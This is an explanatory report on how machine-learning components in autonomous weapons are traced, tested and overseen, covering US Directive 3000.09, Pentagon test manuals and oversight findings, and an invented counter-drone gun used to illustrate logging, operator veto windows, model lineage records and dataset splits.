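# Tracing and explaining the decisions of autonomous weapons that use machine learning, and how operators monitor and control them

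## What the learned parts of an autonomous weapon do and what a trace must show

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some older systems work entirely by written rules. A ship's defensive gun, for example, may fire on any radar track that is fast enough and close enough, and an engineer can find the line of code behind each shot. Newer systems also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. These components usually recognise objects in data from cameras or other sensors, and engineers can't attribute a recognition error to a particular line of code. Engineers address this problem with traceability, a set of practices for linking what a weapon did to what its sensors received, the data that shaped its models, and the tests it passed.

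Such components are already in use. Automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are routine in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The paper is less clear about full autonomy. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone, with Russia's V2U the closest, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Both statements can hold only if "true" autonomy means much more than selecting and engaging a target. In the United States, a congressional watchdog reported in October 2026 on Pentagon weapons and projects with AI capabilities. Officials conceded that these do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't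 always followed, report shows* (2026).

### Who selects the target

International forums had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons as of March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The US Department of Defense has its own definition in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does rather than by technical sophistication, so a simple weapon can count as autonomous when a more sophisticated one may not.

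A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and identify objects, rank them, time the shot and home in on the target. Even a missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous, provided that tactics maximize the chance that only the selected target is in the seeker's view. The operator has to select an individual target or a discrete group, such as one particular flight of aircraft. A weapon instructed to attack any tank of a given model is not semi-autonomous, because the weapon selects which tank to attack.

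An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself, but it is designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive classes it as a type of autonomous weapon because it needs no operator input to fire. The directive does not define "fully autonomous", which ordinarily means an autonomous weapon designed without this way for an operator to stop it.

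These definitions date from January 2023 and may change. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a presidential memorandum that orders an updated directive, and CSIS gives the deadline as 90 days from June 5, 2026. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing terms. Bondar and Mande would go further and extend the definition to the software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to many weapons at once. Even if the definition stays the same, a record that starts at the weapon's own camera will miss the choice of target when software in a command post makes it.

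### An invented example: a gun that defends a base against drones

Consider a gun that protects a base from small drones. The gun is an invention, and so are its figures.

| Property | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Camera | 30 frames a second |
| Classes | drone, bird, crewed aircraft |
| Selection rule | drone score of 0.90 or more for 15 frames in a row |
| Veto window | 4 seconds after selection |
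| If the operator does nothing | the gun fires |

Fifteen frames take half a second, so the weapon fires on a drone that scores high from the start about four and a half seconds later. A single frame at 0.89 resets the count to zero.

This is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, used for a purpose the directive treats as familiar, the local defence of a staffed installation against equipment rather than people. It would be semi-autonomous if it fired only after the operator confirmed the target. The camera, model and screen could stay the same, but the gun would hold its fire if the operator did nothing, whereas now it shoots. Requiring confirmation would also put a human action in the log for every shot, while under the veto system the log of a normal shot contains none. An investigator who wants to know whether anyone was really supervising therefore needs to know what was on the screen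 and whether four seconds was enough to act on it.

### From pixels to class scores

The gun's classifier receives a small image as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. The first layer of the model multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sums, for instance replacing every negative result with zero. The results feed the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. At the end three numbers remain, one for each class. Call them $z_{drone}$, $z_{bird}$ and $z_{aircraft}$. A standard formula, the softmax, turns them into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

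$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_{drone}} + e^{z_{bird}} + e^{z_{aircraft}}}$$

If the three numbers are 4.0, 1.2 and 0.1, the scores are about 0.925 for drone, 0.056 for bird and 0.019 for crewed aircraft, and the frame counts towards the fifteen.

Training sets the weights, which start out more or less random. Software repeatedly runs labelled photographs through the model, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Nobody chooses the weights, and generally no single weight stands for a rotor or a wing. The full list of multiplications and additions therefore shows exactly how the model computed a score of 0.925, but it is useless to anyone who wants a reason for that score.

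What the model learns depends on its training photographs as well as its design. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a vision component that triggers a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape of the sign. The gun could go wrong in the same way. If most of the drones in its training photographs are in open sky and most of the birds are in front of trees, the classifier can separate the two by background. It will then do well on test photographs from the same collection, but could mistake a gull in the open sky above the runway for a drone.

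The softmax can also mislead, because its scores must add up to 1 even when the object belongs to none of the three classes. If a party balloon produces the numbers −1, −4 and −5, all of them low, the drone score is still 0.94, since only the differences between the numbers count. Real classifiers may or may not respond to balloons this way, but the formula allows it. A score of 0.94 can be read as a 94% chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against outcomes.

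Sparrow, Tate and colleagues wrote *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018) for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. The paper makes the broader point that a classifier can fail to meet its users' needs even when its code has no bugs and its design has no errors. For example, a classifier trained on house cats and tigers will probably do badly with cougars, which is a problem if its users need it to recognise them.

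### Perceiving, reasoning, selecting

A class score is only the start of an engagement. Sparrow and colleagues divide a machine's decision into perceiving, reasoning and selecting a course of action. They avoid the word "decide" for the last stage because the machine has already decided whether a patch of pixels is an object, what kind of object it is, and how many there are.

In the gun, perception turns the light on the camera chip into an entry such as "object 7, bearing 117 degrees, drone 0.925". The entry goes into the world model, the system's picture of the objects around it and of its own state. Sparrow and colleagues describe this model as a database. Reasoning uses the entries to link object 7 in this frame to object 7 in the last one, keep the count towards fifteen and project where the object is heading. Selection then picks an action, either to keep watching or to start the veto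 window and prepare to fire. The classifier is a learned component, while the count and the threshold are written rules.

To someone standing next to the gun, several different faults would all look like a shot at the wrong target. Suppose the gun fires at a gull. The classifier may have scored the gull as a drone, which would be a fault of perception. Or every score may have been right, and the gun correctly selected a drone after fifteen frames. Then, during the veto window, the drone and the gull crossed in the image, the tracking software swapped them, and the selection passed to the gull. That would be a fault of reasoning. In a fault of selection, the gun has a correct picture of two drones, one closing on the fuel store and one drifting away, and fires at the one drifting away. The camera could also be at fault.

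A worse case is what Sparrow and colleagues call an incomplete world model, as opposed to an incorrect one. For example, the base launches its own drone, and the classifier correctly identifies it as a drone with a score of 0.97. The tracking is perfect and the rule works as written. But the gun has no class or field for "ours", so it fires on a friendly drone even though every entry in its world model is true. A trace of this engagement would show no malfunction at any stage, so whoever reads it also has to know what is missing from the record.

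The division into stages is partly a convenience. Sparrow and colleagues note in a footnote that some AI methods, and people in many circumstances, do not cleanly separate perception, reasoning and selection. A single network that turned pixels directly into firing commands would have no boundary between stages where measurements could be taken. The Department of Defense guidebook uses four parts: observe, orient, decide and act. It warns that delay, noise or miscalibration in one part can cause larger problems in the others, so parts that pass their own tests can still fail when combined. The same warning applies to the three-stage version.

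### Why tests from outside cannot settle it

The main technical case for tracing comes from Sparrow and colleagues, who argue that complex autonomous systems cannot be tested thoroughly enough to rely on error counts alone. If they could, one could argue that a weapon's learned weights don't matter as long as it works.

A system's behaviour depends on its current inputs, the contents of its memory, the mission and the actions open to it. The guidebook lists weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces, each with many factors of its own, and puts the number of combinations easily in the range of billions to trillions. Just ten factors with ten settings each make ten billion combinations, and testing a gun once in each, at one trial a minute, day and night, would take about 19,000 years.

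Engineers test aircraft under only a few conditions and rely on physics to predict how they will behave in between. A learned component may have no physical model that predicts its outputs. Without one, good results at noon and at dusk do not show that the component will work at four in the afternoon. Sparrow and colleagues expect responses so nonlinear that standard experimental designs cannot guarantee coverage.

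Random sampling can put a limit on the gun's error rate without testing every possible case. If the gun gets through $n$ independent trials without one wrong engagement, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly $3/n$. A thousand clean trials give a bound of 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million requires three million. The bound holds only if the trials come from the same mix of conditions that the gun will meet in service, and Sparrow and colleagues hold that this mix is likely to be unknown even without an enemy. That seems slightly too strong for a fixed gun. A base could film its own sky for a year, draw test cases from the film, and get a reasonable estimate of how often the gun mistakes local birds for drones. But an attack is not a random draw from those conditions, because anyone who learns that the gun handles white drones badly against cloud will send white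 drones on cloudy days.

Sparrow and colleagues conclude that mission results and "black box" testing, which looks only at inputs and outputs, cannot verify that such a system's decisions are dependable, and that assessors need to see inside. They are convincing about the limits of both methods, but they do not establish that seeing inside will be enough, and they concede that even testing with full access to the internals cannot cover every case. They propose an assurance argument, a case built from all the available evidence, and point to explosives, which the military fields based on analyses that put the chance of catastrophe below one in a million or one in ten million. This comparison makes learned components look easier to assure than they are, because analysts of explosives can reason from chemistry, while nobody has an equivalent theory of how a trained classifier will label an unfamiliar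 bird. In 2018 they called instrumenting machine decision-making an open challenge. The 2025 guidebook still lists black-box components among its main difficulties and says that directly evaluating a model's internal algorithm can be impossible.

The argument does not apply to simple systems. Sparrow and colleagues say ordinary testing works for anti-lock brakes, because the brakes compare an easily understood sensor reading with a threshold. The gun's selection rule is just as simple. Testers can feed it made-up score sequences, including one with fourteen high-scoring frames and a dip, and check it almost exhaustively. They should test the rule separately and save the harder methods for the classifier.

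### Three kinds of traceability

Engineers use the word "traceability" for three different links, and a supplier can truthfully promise one while the buyer hears another.

Traceability from requirement to test means that each thing the weapon must do or must never do is linked to a test with a result. If a gun must not engage crewed aircraft, someone should be able to name the trials that checked this and the conditions they covered. Traceability from data to model means that anyone holding the model file now running in the gun can find the photographs, labels and training run that produced it. Traceability from input to action means keeping a decision trace, a time-stamped record that links what the sensors received to what the system inferred, chose and did. The Department of Defense directive includes "traceable" among its principles for AI, but the wording of that principle concerns methods,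 data sources, design procedures and documentation. A gun could have excellent records of all of these and none of why it fired on a particular occasion.

Testers rely most on the first and the last. They need to know what counts as a pass, and when a trial fails, they need readings from between the stages to tell whether the cause was a bad score or a swapped track. Putting those readings in a form people can compare with what was actually in the sky takes work, because a machine's world model is typically nothing like a human's.

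Operators need very little of this information, but they need it immediately. In the four-second window, the gun's operator can use the image of the object, its class, the time left and a control that stops the shot. A history of the training data would only distract the operator. Sparrow and colleagues warn that more information can overload an operator and clutter the display.

The commander has to decide earlier whether to switch the gun on, for example on a foggy night during the autumn migration. The link between requirements and tests is useful for this decision because it can show gaps, such as a lack of testing in fog or changes to the model since it was tested.

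Investigators need all three links, and they follow them backwards. Suppose the gun has shot down a gull. The decision trace shows fifteen frames with drone scores above 0.90 on an object that the stored images show to be a bird, so the error was in the classifier rather than the tracking. The trace also records the model version. The records for that version show four thousand bird photographs, hardly any of them of gulls against open sky, and the test report shows that the bird trials took place inland. The cause is now clear enough to act on, and it affects more than one gun. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines that share a design and training are likely to fail in the same way, perhaps at the same time. Every base with that model version therefore has the same problem with gulls. Without the version number in the trace, investigators could not have told which other guns to switch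 off.

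## Turn the rules on traceability into requirements that can be tested

A supplier has no duty to record the model version in the gun's trace unless the buyer requires it. Military buyers take many of their requirements from policy documents, which are loosely worded. Several governments want AI that people can understand, audit or explain, but their policies don't define a test for whether a gun meets that requirement. The buyer has to write the test and needs a contract that lets testers run it.

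### The US directive in 2012 and 2023

The first version of Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012, required the operator's interface to provide "traceable feedback on system status". The 2023 version changed "traceable" to "transparent" and added that the interface should make clear, for example, which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The 2023 glossary does not define "transparent", so the reason for the change is unclear. Read literally, traceable feedback lets someone follow a status message back to its cause, while transparent feedback only has to be visible, so a lamp marked "target selected" might satisfy the newer wording even if the system keeps no log.

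The larger change from the 2012 version is a clause on design, which the Department of Defense added in 2023. It requires a weapon's technology and data to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". An official quoted in a Department of Defense news article understated this addition by calling the update "a clarification, not a major change". However, designers need only do what is "appropriate" and consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement.

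The clause uses the phrase "explainable by", while most discussions of AI are about systems that are explainable *to* someone. Read literally, the clause requires someone on the staff to be able to explain the gun, but doesn't require the gun to explain itself. A person's ability to explain the gun is easier to test, because a tester can show them a recording and ask questions.

The 2023 version also added duties that continue after fielding. The service that owns the weapon must monitor for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who runs the Pentagon's independent test office, sets standards for the data that programmes collect from fielded weapons.

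The gun would be exempt from the directive's strictest check because it is supervised by an operator and defends a staffed installation against equipment. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials must verify, among other things, that someone is watching for changes in the environment, the data inputs and the way people use the weapon. The explainability clause still applies to the gun, but the programme that wants to field it can judge for itself what is "appropriate". The gun would lose its exemption if the supplier later added a night mode that fires with no operator able to intervene.

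The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed on September 3, 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. CSIS notes that the Pentagon must review the directive every year after this update. The meaning of a contract that only cites "Directive 3000.09" could therefore change during the gun's life, so the buyer should copy the directive's wording into the contract.

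### Principles in the US, NATO, the UK and the UN

The US "traceable" principle, adopted in 2020, requires "relevant personnel" to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of "explainability and traceability". It requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods and procedures for verification and validation. In the UK, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), directs project teams to apply the Ministry of Defence's ethical principles, one of which is that relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs.

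The American, British and NATO principles all use the word "appropriate" or "appropriately", but none specifies who decides what is appropriate. The British principle is slightly more useful to a tester because it requires the system's design to explicitly include a means of understanding the system. A tester can ask to see that means and fail a system that lacks one. NATO's principle has "traceability" in its name but, like the American one, does not require a record of individual decisions.

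The UN talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have produced even less on this point. The eleven guiding principles that states endorsed there in 2019 keep humans responsible for decisions to use weapons and require accountability within a human chain of command, but do not mention traceability or explanation. The International Committee of the Red Cross went further in 2021, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The proposed ban depends on a weapon's effects, so a gun whose classifier people cannot interpret could still be allowed if its shots were predictable enough.

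On November 21, 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draw up a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. A programme that buys a gun before the text is ready has to set its requirements without it.

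### What US testers must evaluate

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation*, comes closer to a testable requirement. The independent test office issued it in December 2024 for systems that contain AI, whichever purchasing route they follow. Testers must evaluate "interpretability", the degree to which humans can interpret the model's decisions. They must also evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's behaviour, including outside the conditions it was designed for. Finally, they must evaluate whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome.

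For the gun, this could mean a trial in fog thicker than its specification allows. The testers would record whether the gun still hit drones and whether the operator realised that its scores were no longer reliable.

The manual also requires a test dataset that the developer never sees. It has to represent real operations and include examples unlike the training data. For instance, testers could film gulls above the runway themselves, which would probably show if a classifier was using the background to tell drones from birds.

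However, the manual does not set a pass mark for any of this. Testers must evaluate interpretability, but two competent teams could disagree about whether the same gun is interpretable enough. Programmes have to set the pass mark themselves, preferably before they see the results.

The manual concentrates on supervised learning, meaning training on labelled examples, which the test office considered the most mature area for its procedures. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The gun's classifier learned from labelled photographs, so the manual covers it. If the supplier then added a component, trained by reinforcement learning, that chooses which of five incoming drones to shoot first, the manual would not cover that component. Nor would it cover a generative model that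 writes a sentence on the operator's screen about each selection, although both additions would affect the engagement. The directive would still require rigorous testing of the whole weapon, but the testers would have to invent the procedures for these additions.

The gap already matters. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, lists "agentic AI" among the Pentagon uses it examined. Agentic systems carry out multi-step tasks and usually run on generative models. The test office has promised to update the manual when procedures for the excluded methods mature.

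### From a phrase to a pass mark

To test whether a weapon is "explainable by relevant personnel", a buyer has to name the person, the question they must answer, the time allowed and how often the answer must be right. For the gun, the requirements might look like this (all figures are invented).

| Person | Question | Time limit | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Is the object that the gun has selected a drone? | 2 seconds | 95% right for drones, and 95% right for other objects |
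| Commander | Has this model version passed trials in tonight's conditions? | 10 minutes | 20 of 20 sample nights |
| Investigator | Which part of the system caused this wrong engagement? | 2 working days | 18 of 20 planted faults |

The operator gets two seconds of the four-second veto window because deciding to stop the shot and pressing the control also take time. The pass mark has two parts to catch operators who trust the gun too much. Suppose only three of the 60 selections in a test are gulls. An operator who answers "drone" every time without looking gets 57 right, or 95%, but fails the two-part mark because they get every gull wrong.

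The number of trials matters as much as the percentage. "19 out of 20" is also 95%, but it is a weak test, because an operator who is right only 90% of the time will pass it by luck about 39% of the time. The $3/n$ rule for the gun's error rate also works for operators. To be 95% confident that an operator is right at least 95% of the time, testers need about 60 correct answers in a row (exactly 59 without rounding). If the requirement allows one mistake, the operator needs 92 right out of 93. For the gun, testers would need one run of this length for drones and another for everything else, spread over several operators, because one person's results are weak evidence of how others will perform.

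By a similar calculation, if investigators find the cause of 18 out of 20 planted faults, the test only shows that they succeed more than about 72% of the time. That rate may be acceptable for people who have two days and can ask for more data, but the requirement should state it.

Testers know the answer to each question in the table in advance, because they know what they flew past the gun, which nights the trial reports cover, and which fault they planted, perhaps by swapping two tracks in a recording. A question such as "Why did the model give this gull a drone score of 0.93?" has no answer that testers can write down beforehand, and a convincing explanation can be wrong. A buyer can still demand an answer, but checking it takes experiments on the model.

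The directive is more precise about behaviour than about explanation, and testers can use its definition of an unintended engagement almost unchanged. An engagement is unintended if the weapon uses force on anyone or anything that its commanders or operators had not meant to target. Shooting a gull or the base's own drone therefore counts as a failure, even if every component worked as designed.

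A technical standard can help define the features that support an explanation. IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published standard 7001, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems*, in 2021. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, the public, certifiers and accident investigators. For users, level 1 is roughly a manual with example scenarios, and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3 the user can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4 the user can ask what it would do in a given situation. A level 5 system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

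A higher level is not always better for the gun. Its operator has no time to request and read a reason during the four-second veto window, so level 3 is useful only after the shot. The training that comes with level 2 probably helps the operator more during that window. Level 4 would suit a commander who wants to know, before switching the gun on, how it would treat a gull against a clear sky. The buyer can specify a separate level for each group.

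An inspector can check these levels by confirming that the feature is present. But a gun could have a working "why" button whose explanations no operator understands, so the specification needs both the level and the pass mark.

### Rights to the model, the data and the logs

Testers need the supplier's cooperation to run most of these tests. Manual 5000.101 makes the programme manager responsible for giving testers access to the model's training data and technical specifications. It also lists what testers should try to have written into the contract, including the training and validation data, the model's architecture and trained weights, details of the training method, and software emulations of the system. With an emulation, testers could run a year of film through the gun's software in a few days.

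But the testers only "inform" the contract, which somebody else negotiates and signs. The list also doesn't explicitly include logs from the gun once it is in service, which an investigator would need most. The buyer should add these logs explicitly and specify their format, the storage period and the right to read them without the supplier's software.

US procurement rules generally give the government broad rights in software whose development it paid for, and narrower rights in software a company developed at its own expense. A company that trained a drone classifier for several customers will want to keep its weights and photographs to itself, since the weights could be its most valuable property and some of the photographs may belong to another customer. The government can usually buy wider access, but the price will be much higher once it has ordered two hundred guns.

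GAO found that the Pentagon's policies, like those of three other agencies, did not require officials to collect lessons from buying AI, such as useful contract terms on data rights and testing. This makes it harder for the department to learn from earlier deals. In a separate report, GAO recommended that testers contribute to a programme's acquisition strategy, when contract terms can still be negotiated. The department agreed with seven of that report's thirteen recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

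If a vendor still withholds the model, testers can ask to inspect it on the vendor's premises, or to run their own film through a sealed copy that returns only scores. They can fit a recorder that captures the camera feed and the gun's commands. The manual also mentions differential testing, which compares similar systems and treats disagreements as signs of a fault. Testers could train their own classifier and examine every image on which it and the vendor's model disagree.

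Access to the scores is worth negotiating hard for, even without access to anything else. Suppose, again with invented figures, that testers show the gun a thousand gulls and it never selects one. Without the scores, this looks like a perfect result. The scores might show that on forty occasions a gull's score stayed above 0.90 for fourteen frames, one short of selection, and then dropped. The gun would then be much closer to shooting gulls than its record suggests, and a slightly steadier camera could be enough to make it select one.

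When a vendor refuses to provide even the scores, the testers should report what they could not examine. The approving official can then restrict the gun to conditions that the outside tests covered, or require the operator to confirm each target. Both restrictions take away capability that the buyer has paid for, so the stronger remedy is a contract that withholds payment until the vendor delivers the model and the log format.

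The June 2026 presidential memorandum bars vendors from disabling deployed models without approval, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* also mentions degrading or materially modifying a system. A ban on unapproved changes would help an investigator who needs to know which model was in use when a weapon fired, but it is hard to enforce if the government can't examine the model for changes.

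### What programmes and test offices do in practice

For its October 2026 review, GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. Four said that none of their project's requirements were aligned with the department's Responsible AI tenets, so a tester on one of those projects may have no requirement to test against that reflects the tenets. The tenets are six broad commitments from a 2021 memo that include testing and real-time monitoring. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment.

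Six respondents had identified risks in operational use. This may be the most reassuring of the results that NPR reported as worrying, because teams that look for risks usually find some. The answers from the four that had identified none are harder to interpret. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said some of the projects were at an early stage.

The survey shows that some projects went ahead without the requirements four years after the memo, but it has clear limits. It ran from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), so the answers were more than a year old when GAO published them. GAO cautioned that ten projects can't represent the department, which had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026 and thought the real number was higher. The projects included surveillance and planning tools as well as targeting systems.

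The tenets carry more weight for weapons than the "memo" Czyz called them when speaking to NPR, because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's 2022 Responsible AI implementation plan, which builds on them. In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February. A council meant to settle problems between departments did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to fix the staffing and give the council a charter, but had done neither by October 22, 2026.

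The independent test office has lost far more people. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which reports GAO's June 2026 findings. Staffing had recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some left the list for ordinary reasons, because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, but the total had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years.

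A gun against small drones might never have been on the list, because the Pentagon often buys urgent equipment through a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, and the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on that route in February 2026. The office's staff warned GAO that the services could use such routes to avoid tests that the law requires. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, so the office has fewer people to extend Manual 5000.101 to generative AI, as it promised to do. Some remaining staff told GAO that they now cover programmes outside their expertise.

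Test records are another weak point. The office keeps its test data in a repository that the Institute for Defense Analyses manages under contract, and an investigator who wants to know which trials a model passed depends on it remaining available. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raised the question of whether the Pentagon should have its own repository.

### Speed against scrutiny

Hegseth defended this trade in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His AI strategy of January 2026 sets new deadlines, calls for an "AI-first" force, and directs the department to buy models free of vendors' usage restrictions. Removing those restrictions gives the military more freedom to use a model but does not let testers inspect its internals. In November 2026 he issued guidance to shorten approvals for the kind of weapon in the example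 (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

The argument against delay is strong for a gun like this. If approval takes a year, the base has no gun for that year, and drones may hit its fuel store. Delay can also make the classifier less accurate, because a model trained on last year's drones will have to identify this year's. And testing on a range will never show everything that a few weeks in service would.

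Critics say the Pentagon is cutting the tests that would show whether its weapons work. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth what would protect US troops and allies if a revised Directive 3000.09 compressed testing or reduced commanders' judgement over the use of force. The Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter that called the cuts to the test office "costly and reckless". GAO found a greater risk that weapons reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but no confirmed cases. That is only mildly reassuring, because the office that would have documented such cases has shrunk.

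Some forms of scrutiny take much longer than others, though both sides tend to treat them alike. Recording scores and model versions takes storage and some engineering, but hardly delays a gun if the supplier plans for it. The 59 operator trials with drones, run on recorded film at five minutes each, take about five hours. Committee reviews and late negotiations over data rights can take months. Hegseth's argument supports cutting the committees, and the directive already exempts the gun from review by the most senior one. His argument gives little reason to drop the logging clause or lose the people who would run the trials.

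## Link each fielded model to its data, training and tests

The model version in the gun's log is only useful if someone can look it up in the lineage record, which consists of the documents and identifiers that link a fielded model to its data, training, changes and tests. Software engineers have kept similar records for decades, and they can usually rebuild an old program from its source code. A classifier is harder to rebuild because its behaviour also depends on thousands of photographs, the people who labelled them and the random numbers that the training software used.

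### What the lineage record contains

The record for each model needs to start with a fixed list of the photographs in each version of its dataset, with a hash for each file. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file's contents, and it changes if even one pixel changes. A folder name is not enough to identify a version, because someone may delete the blurred images without changing the name.

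The labelling rules need a version number as well. If one team labels any unclear distant speck "bird" and another leaves such specks out, they will produce different training sets from the same photographs. A gun trained on the first set may learn to ignore distant drones.

The training code and its settings come next. The objective function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training, is one setting to check early because it determines how much more heavily training penalises missing a drone than mistaking a gull for one. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a chemical alarm whose contractor earns rewards for detecting attacks. Training then penalises missed attacks so heavily that false alarms may make the device unusable.

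Data, code and settings may not be enough to recreate the model. Training software uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the photographs, and several runs on the same inputs can produce different models, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). Recording the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, helps. But some processors add numbers in a varying order, so small differences can remain. The record therefore has to include the trained weights.

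The weights often change again before they reach the weapon. The gun's computer is smaller than the supplier's, so engineers may round each weight from 32 bits to 8, which shrinks a model with ten million weights from 40 megabytes to 10. Rounding also changes the model's outputs. For one drone, the model produced the numbers 4.0, 1.2 and 0.1, which gave a drone score of 0.925. If rounding lowers the first number to 3.6, the score falls to 0.892, and the frame resets the count to zero instead of adding to it. Under the manual, testers should consider such effects, so a test report has to name the compressed file as well as the model it came from.

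The last entries are the test results and the approval, including the conditions it covers. The gun is exempt from senior review, but the Department of Defense directive says acquisition guidance must require programmes to document why a weapon qualifies for the exemption, before formal development and again before fielding. The approval should also name the software settings around the model. Tan describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission under supervision but, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, wait for an operator's decision to engage. An investigator could not tell from the model's fingerprint alone which mode was on.

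### Data cards and model cards

Few people will read a list of forty thousand fingerprints, so developers summarise the record in short documents called cards. A data card describes a dataset. The items the guidebook lists for it include the source of the data, when and why the data were collected, example labels, every transformation and any known limitations. A model card covers a model's intended use, performance under various conditions and known shortcomings.

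The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) adopted data cards in 2021. Its *Enabling AI with Data Cards* (2021) explains that the cards are useful because data change over time and developers who retrain a model need to know what data their predecessors used. Manual 5000.101 now requires both kinds of card in a programme's test strategy.

A card that lists "four thousand bird photographs" describes the gun's training data accurately but omits the fact that hardly any of them show gulls against open sky. The buyer should ask for counts by species, background and weather, and for the list of files behind those counts. The buyer should also ask for a separate count of synthetic images, because if the supplier pasted computer-generated drones onto photographs of clouds, the classifier may have learned to detect signs of the pasting rather than the drones themselves.

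The Department of Defense guidebook treats a detailed model card as a good sign about a contractor. That seems fair, but the contractor wrote the card, and there is little official help in judging the model and data it describes. Pentagon policy requires programmes to verify, validate and accredit their models and data, but in February 2025 the department had not yet published procedures for doing this with machine learning.

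Cards also go out of date. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) publishes a toolkit for AI projects, and CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle* includes a question on whether the programme and the vendor have budgeted for updating the cards. The toolkit's card templates, in CDAO's *Appendix 10. Data and Model Card Templates and Guidance*, come with a table of who supplies which fields. Without a named person for each field, the card on file will probably still describe the gun's first model when the fourth is in service.

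### Four kinds of dataset

Manual 5000.101 divides data into four kinds:

| Dataset | Use | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it | Developers |
| Validation | Developers check progress and choose settings | Developers |
| Test | Measures the finished model | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Measures performance in realistic and unfamiliar conditions | Testers only |

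Testers may examine the training and validation data too. The independent test set may not share a single instance with the other three.

Keeping the independent set from developers prevents them from choosing a model by its score on that set, which would tend to inflate the score. Suppose a supplier trains twenty models that are all really 90% accurate and compares them on the same 400 test images. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so if the models' errors are unrelated, the best of the twenty will typically score about 93%. The supplier picks that model and reports 93% in good faith, but its accuracy on images that played no part in the choice will be about 90%.

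The ban on shared instances does not make the training and test sets independent, because neighbouring frames from the gun's camera are almost identical. If someone splits the frames of one film at random between the two sets, no frame appears in both, but the classifier is tested on nearly the same images it was trained on. Whoever splits the data should keep all the frames from each flight, and preferably from each day and site, in the same set.

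An independent test set also becomes less useful once testers tell the supplier which gull clips the gun failed on, because the supplier can then train for those clips. On splitting data, CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024) warns programmes that "you will almost certainly get it wrong the first time" and recommends saving some data for later. The manual calls for the independent set to grow over time, which helps, provided testers keep enough of the old clips to compare one version with the next.

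### From a requirement to a network, and the assurance case

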